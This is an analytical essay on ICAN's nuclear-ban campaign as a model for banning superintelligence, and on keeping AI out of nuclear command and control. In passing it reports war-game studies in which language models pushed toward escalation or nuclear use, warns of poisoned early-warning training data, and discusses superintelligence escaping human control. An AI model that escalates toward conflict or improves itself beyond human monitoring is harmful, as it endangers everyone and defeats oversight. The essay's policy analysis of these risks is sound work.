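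Some allied states are moving away from ICAN's position. Finland's parliament voted in June 2026 to lift a decades-old ban on nuclear weapons (Chu 2026, *Finland's parliament votes to lift decades-old ban on nuclear weapons*). Lithuania may follow. Its president said in July that party leaders were "practically unanimous" in wanting to remove a similar ban from the constitution (Loesel 2026, *Lithuania to lift ban on nukes, president says*). Both countries border Russia, and fear of Russia is the obvious explanation. This suggests that any stigma the treaty created was weaker than that fear.

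Norway's change is more striking, because Norway hosted the first humanitarian conference and paid for ICAN's staff in Geneva. In October 2026 its government was consulting on whether to let its sovereign wealth fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons for NATO states, according to IBTimes UK's *World's Richest Sovereign Fund Eyes Nuclear-Weapons Firms* (2026).

Divestment is weaker evidence for ICAN than it used to be. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the number of financial institutions investing in nuclear weapons producers fell about 9% after the treaty, from 287 to 260. *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, an article by ICAN staff member Muñoz, reports a fall of a quarter since 2021, which implies a higher starting point. But the number has since risen to 301, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*. Malay Mail put the rise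 at 15% in a year. These institutions held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, over $195 billion more than in the previous analysis, though higher share prices may explain part of the increase.

The treaty was in force both when the number of investors fell and when it rose, so the treaty alone cannot explain both changes. Individual decisions are easier to interpret. Williams notes that the largest Dutch pension fund dropped nuclear weapons producers in 2019, but the fund also dropped tobacco companies, which suggests a broader ethical policy. To credit the treaty, campaigners would need to find a fund that gave the treaty as its reason for selling and had not already been planning to sell.

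### What survey experiments show

Experiments can give stronger evidence about cause, because researchers decide at random who sees which argument. In August 2019 Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan and 1,219 in the United States. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. One group in each country then said whether their country should join, while the other groups read one of four reasons to oppose the treaty before answering. Three were government arguments that the treaty would weaken nuclear protection, that it lacked effective verification, and that it would undermine the NPT. The fourth applied social pressure through a made-up claim that most people like the respondent opposed the treaty.

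Criticism of the treaty had no detectable effect on support for it in Japan. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports 75% support among people who read no criticism and between 72% and 75% in every group. The survey began on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, which may have strengthened people's feelings.

Americans were much easier to persuade. Among those who heard no criticism of the treaty, 64.7% supported joining it, according to the researchers' article, Almendron's *75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know*. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis and confirmed the main results in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. The argument about verification cut support by 19.1 percentage points and the one about security by 17.0, and either was enough to turn a clear majority into a minority.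 Social pressure cut it by 10.4 points and the argument about the NPT by 8.4. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) reported in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that people's general opposition to nuclear arms barely changed, even as their support for the treaty fell.

The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is safe. That is almost the same level of support that the nuclear treaty had before people heard the case against it. Governments and AI companies could make similar arguments about verification and security, and support for an AI ban might fall just as far.

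The surveys don't show whether the treaty changed public opinion, because none of them measured opinion before it existed. They also don't show that public opinion changes governments. Japan's government declined even to observe the 2026 conference, although a large majority of Japanese people had wanted their country to join the treaty. The Netherlands is a better case for ICAN. Williams reports that its parliament, under pressure from activists and a petition with 40,000 signatures, ordered the government to attend the 2017 negotiations. Campaigners can fairly claim credit for that, but the government then voted against the treaty.

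Melissa Parke of ICAN claims a more recent success. Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the 2026 conference, and France expanded its law on compensation for test victims during the conference. Parke told reporters that both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The timing suggests a link, since governments like to have something to announce, but it doesn't show that either government acted because of the conference. France has had a compensation law since 2010, seven years before the treaty. Helping test victims also doesn't require either country to give up a weapon.

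### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Superintelligence has no survivors to testify because nobody has built it. States can ban a weapon before it does harm, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, and much of the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons was also a forecast, including the warnings about what a nuclear war would do to the climate. But the surveys suggest that survivors matter. Baron and his colleagues think Japan's public is so receptive to ICAN's message because of the country's experience of the bomb. Americans have no such experience and changed their minds after reading one argument. No country has experience of superintelligence, so public opinion on it could shift as easily anywhere.

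Private companies build both nuclear weapons and AI. Don't Bank on the Bomb lists 25 nuclear weapons producers, including BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. These companies build nuclear weapons to government order, while AI companies choose their own projects and have many customers. That should make a ban on AI easier to impose in one respect, because governments can outlaw what a company does but can't legally bind a nuclear-armed state against its will. But having many customers also gives AI companies money and popular products that they can use to fight the law. Pressure from investors may not last, given that money has returned to nuclear weapons producers.

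The civilian uses of AI are a more serious difficulty. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and the NPT lets countries run reactors under inspection. Inspections work because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. No equivalent material separates a useful AI model from a dangerous one. Governments could limit the computing power used to train a model, but better methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount. Advocates of a ban reply that it would not affect today's AI products. That answers the worry about losing useful tools, but someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers and revise that decision as the technology changes.

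ICAN also had time that AI campaigners may not have. Its treaty came ten years after its launch, and companies release more capable AI models every few months. But most of those ten years went into building a majority of willing governments, which then negotiated the treaty in less than four months. Williams calls this possibly the fastest disarmament negotiation in history. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions each took more than a year. The nuclear talks went quickly largely because the negotiators left verification for later. Negotiators of a superintelligence ban could hardly do the same, because its members would need to know at once whether anyone was cheating.

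The biggest difference is that a superintelligence ban might protect nobody if a single state stayed out and built superintelligence, because the danger would not stop at that state's borders. A landmine ban protects people in every country that stops laying mines, even if the United States keeps its own. ICAN could begin without the great powers and hope to influence them later, but AI campaigners would have to persuade the countries with the largest AI industries before those countries built superintelligence.

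Advocates of a ban reply that no state has anything to gain from superintelligence. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and it would kill its makers along with everyone else. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. On this view, leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would want a treaty and help enforce it.

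The argument can persuade only governments that accept its premise. The website acknowledges that some leaders might take the gamble even if they expected a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It therefore proposes monitoring and, as a last resort, military force, citing the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is not very reassuring because, according to Williams, Iran afterwards refused to abandon the programme and halted international inspections.

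### Two designs that rely on enforcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI. Because the two governments don't trust each other, each would need proof that the other was complying. Members would track the specialised chips that advanced AI requires and let inspectors check how they were being used.

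MIRI's design addresses the problem of countries staying out by starting with the two that matter most. But it gives up the ability to begin without Washington's consent, which is what attracts campaigners to ICAN. Stigma might still help persuade the two governments to negotiate, but the agreement would not depend on it afterwards.

Under a second proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. These countries cannot win a race to superintelligence but would suffer from its outcome. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that no small group had to confront a superpower alone.

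Members would then restrict exports of AI chips and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would increase the penalties in stages known in advance, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, though few of them could carry out that threat against a nuclear-armed state. An outsider could escape the penalties by joining a verification system like MIRI's. As more countries joined, the penalties would do more damage to those still outside, until even the superpowers preferred to stop racing.

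The middle-power plan starts where ICAN did but uses economic pressure instead of shame. Its supporters accept that the pressure has to come early, because a government that believes it is close to superintelligence, and to permanent dominance over its rivals, might put up with almost any sanctions for a year or two.

The plan also needs the countries that ICAN found hardest to win. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essentials to the industry. All three rely on American nuclear protection, and none has joined the nuclear ban treaty. Joining would have strained their alliances with the United States, and under this plan they would have to go further and impose sanctions on the United States.

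## ICAN's campaign to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons

ICAN also campaigns on AI, but only to keep it out of the systems that watch for nuclear attacks, advise leaders and launch weapons. The campaign is not about superintelligence, and its argument does not depend on forecasts of how capable AI will become, because even ordinary software could help start a nuclear war by misreading satellite data.

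ICAN took up the subject early. It held a one-day meeting in Geneva with about a dozen academics, policymakers and activists at a time when, it wrote, experts were "just beginning to look into" how machine learning and cyberattacks might affect the risk of nuclear war. ICAN saw little confidence in any easy solution and little public engagement. It thought it could help engage the public, and planned a larger project with support from a Swiss lottery.

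Melissa Parke set out the full argument in an article for Project Syndicate in November 2023, a week after Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. She complained that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a shared understanding of AI's risks without mentioning nuclear weapons systems. She also argued that leaving the final launch decision to a human would not be enough, because machines would shape what that person saw and how long the person had to think.

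In January 2025 ICAN held a webinar with IPPNW, the doctors' federation it grew out of, and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation that also works on disarmament. According to IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI*, the speakers included Parke, Geoffrey Hinton and Terumi Tanaka, co-chair of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors. On this one subject, AI campaigners can call on survivors, because a nuclear weapon does the same harm to people whether a person or a machine launches it.

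### How AI could lead to nuclear war

AI could enter nuclear command and control through early warning, analysis, advice to leaders or the launch itself.

Early warning is the most obvious use for AI, because satellites and radars produce more data than people can read quickly. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that AI could detect an attack sooner and so give leaders more time. But it could also report an attack that isn't happening. There have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data to train or test such a system. A system that did well in exercises might fail in its first real emergency. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026)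 warns that nobody might notice until a crisis.

The use of AI in analysis is harder to track. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military systems feed into them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, worries about errors spreading from one system to the next. Suppose a language model summarises intelligence for a conventional operation and an analyst reuses the summary in a wider assessment. A president might then read the conclusion without knowing that AI had shaped it. For this reason, Shanahan thinks language models may pose the more immediate danger, even though they seem remote from nuclear weapons.

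When AI gives advice, the danger is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine more than they should. Parke quotes the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automated systems. Someone who has watched a system be right hundreds of times is unlikely to doubt it the next time, especially when a missile may be minutes away. The person officially making the decision might only be approving the machine's recommendation.

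The advice itself could also be dangerous. Su and colleagues report that several studies and war games have found that language models can contribute to escalation or nuclear use, citing a 2024 paper by Rivera and colleagues on models making military and diplomatic decisions. Such experiments can reveal a worrying tendency, but they cannot show how likely a war is, because a model's choice in an invented crisis does not show whether a real president would follow its advice. Shanahan also says that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear system in a real crisis.

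Handing the launch decision to a machine is the most frightening possibility and probably the least likely. Su and colleagues think that no autonomous nuclear weapon is in operation yet, although Russia is reportedly developing one, the Poseidon underwater vehicle. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. The two statements are compatible only if AI that supports human decisions doesn't count as being "directly" in command and control.

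At each of these points, the shortage of time makes mistakes more dangerous. Under a policy called launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before the enemy's missiles land, which may leave its leaders only minutes to decide, or less if the enemy is a neighbour. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether that missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI itself.

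AI could lengthen or shorten the time for a decision, and people disagree about which it would do. If software detects a launch two minutes earlier, a president has two more minutes to think, unless the military uses them to strike back faster. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, spoke at a forum that ICAN hosted the day before the ban treaty's review conference in November 2026. According to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), he accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less room for deliberation and for calming a crisis.

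AI could also make war more likely without being part of any country's command system. Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all. If AI-assisted sensors could find them all, the country that owns them might fear losing them and use them early in a conflict. Parke and Shanahan both make this argument. Requiring a human to authorise every launch would not prevent this, since a human leader could still order a launch out of fear.

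### The Petrov case

Campaigners often tell the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was monitoring the early-warning system in 1983 when it reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Parke asks whether he would have made the same judgement, or had the chance to, if AI had been involved.

The incident shows that an automated warning system can fail in service and that a sceptical person can catch the error. Parke writes that an immediate report to Petrov's superiors would "surely" have triggered retaliation. That is too strong, because his superiors would have had to make their own decision and might also have had doubts.

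The case also does not show that AI would have done worse. The alarm came from a malfunction in a partly automated system of the 1980s, and a better system might not have raised it. But people might find a modern system harder to doubt if it combined data from many sensors into one confident assessment and could not explain how.

The Petrov case also involved only one officer's decision, and another officer might have trusted the machine. IPPNW says the world has survived its nuclear close calls through luck. If so, relying on human judgement is also a gamble, and the Petrov case supports abolishing nuclear weapons at least as strongly as it supports keeping AI away from them.

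### Abolition or human control

In a submission to the United Nations, ICAN argued that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk that new technology adds. This is true, since AI cannot launch a weapon that doesn't exist. But abolition could take decades, and ICAN's argument doesn't cover what nuclear-armed states should do in the meantime. IPPNW also works for abolition, but until then it wants all nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

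Shanahan would set different limits. He wants humans to keep sole authority over launching nuclear weapons, and he wants military leaders to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments used to plan nuclear options. He would also consider banning AI from other functions if a study found the combined risks too great. But he sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and for the safety and security of existing weapons.

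ICAN could hardly accept the use of AI to design warheads, because Parke wants nuclear-armed states to stop modernising their arsenals immediately, even when they say they are making the weapons "safe". The two sides disagree here mainly about whether the weapons should exist, which better evidence about AI would not settle.

Su and colleagues suggest three steps that nuclear-armed states might agree to: identifying the uses of AI they find most destabilising, improving their crisis hotlines, and banning autonomous nuclear weapons. The ban should be relatively easy to accept, because no state would have to give up a weapon it already relies on.

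They also point out that states have not agreed on what "human control" means. It could mean that a system waits for a person's approval before it acts (a "human in the loop"), or that it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a "human on the loop"). In a crisis lasting minutes, the second arrangement might give people very little control.

In private meetings, officials from some states without nuclear weapons have objected to requiring humans to decide on nuclear use, arguing that such a rule may make human decisions to use the weapons look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, these objections led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

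The objection is serious for ICAN, which has spent years trying to stigmatise nuclear weapons whoever controls them. Parke does not address it in her article, but she avoids the problem by demanding both that AI be kept away from nuclear weapons and that the weapons be eliminated. IPPNW does the same. Their wording makes it hard to read a call for human control as approval of nuclear weapons, but a government could still adopt the first demand, ignore the second and call itself responsible.

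### What nuclear-armed states have accepted

Several nuclear-armed states have accepted versions of human control that differ in scope. In a 2022 document, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover early warning and intelligence analysis, although Shanahan notes that the document does not mention AI.

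On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment concerned AI and included China, but it covered only the decision to use the weapons. A government could keep it while using AI to run its early-warning system and draft the president's options.

Other nuclear-armed states have promised less. At an international summit in 2024, Pakistan, along with the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a plan for military AI that included a point on human control of nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so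 later.

A UN General Assembly resolution from late 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), asks for more than Biden and Xi had promised. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The resolution is not legally binding. It addresses the worry about legitimacy much as ICAN's allies do, by attaching the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each request.

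Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the General Assembly's First Committee approved the resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

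The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own promises on human control. They said it ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. China abstained and gave a similar reason. Russia thought the Assembly should wait until the nuclear-armed states had discussed the matter among themselves. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that these governments wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The stated reasons also make sense on their own, because a state that plans to use AI for early warning would not want the Assembly supervising it.

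The AI resolution met less resistance than the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In December 2016, 35 states voted against opening negotiations on the treaty, while only nine opposed the AI resolution. None of the nine was a NATO member without nuclear weapons. US allies seem to find the resolution easier to accept than a ban, presumably because it lets the United States keep the weapons that protect them.

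Diplomacy has moved slowly since then. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

In July 2026 IPPNW helped initiate a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Pope's summer residence outside Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The meeting's statement, the Rome Declaration, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It does not define "reckless", and the word implies that some integration would be acceptable. This is weaker than the "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons that IPPNW had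 gone there to advocate.

The declaration covers much more than nuclear command. Its full text, in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls on governments to strengthen the norms in the ban treaty and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons. It also calls on them to make possible a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, and to forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop them. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and people worried about advanced AI put their demands into one document, though it does not bind any government.

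ICAN's position also gained support among the ban treaty's members. Their 2023 declaration had referred only to "developments in science and technology in the nuclear domain". By December 2026 they were warning that using AI in nuclear command, control, communication and early-warning systems could increase the danger. They called on nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

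Nuclear-armed states have given up little by promising human control. The ban treaty would require them to give up their arsenals and admit inspectors, but this promise requires neither. Even the General Assembly asked them to report on their safeguards only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Other countries therefore cannot check whether a human still makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, or how much of that decision a machine has already made.
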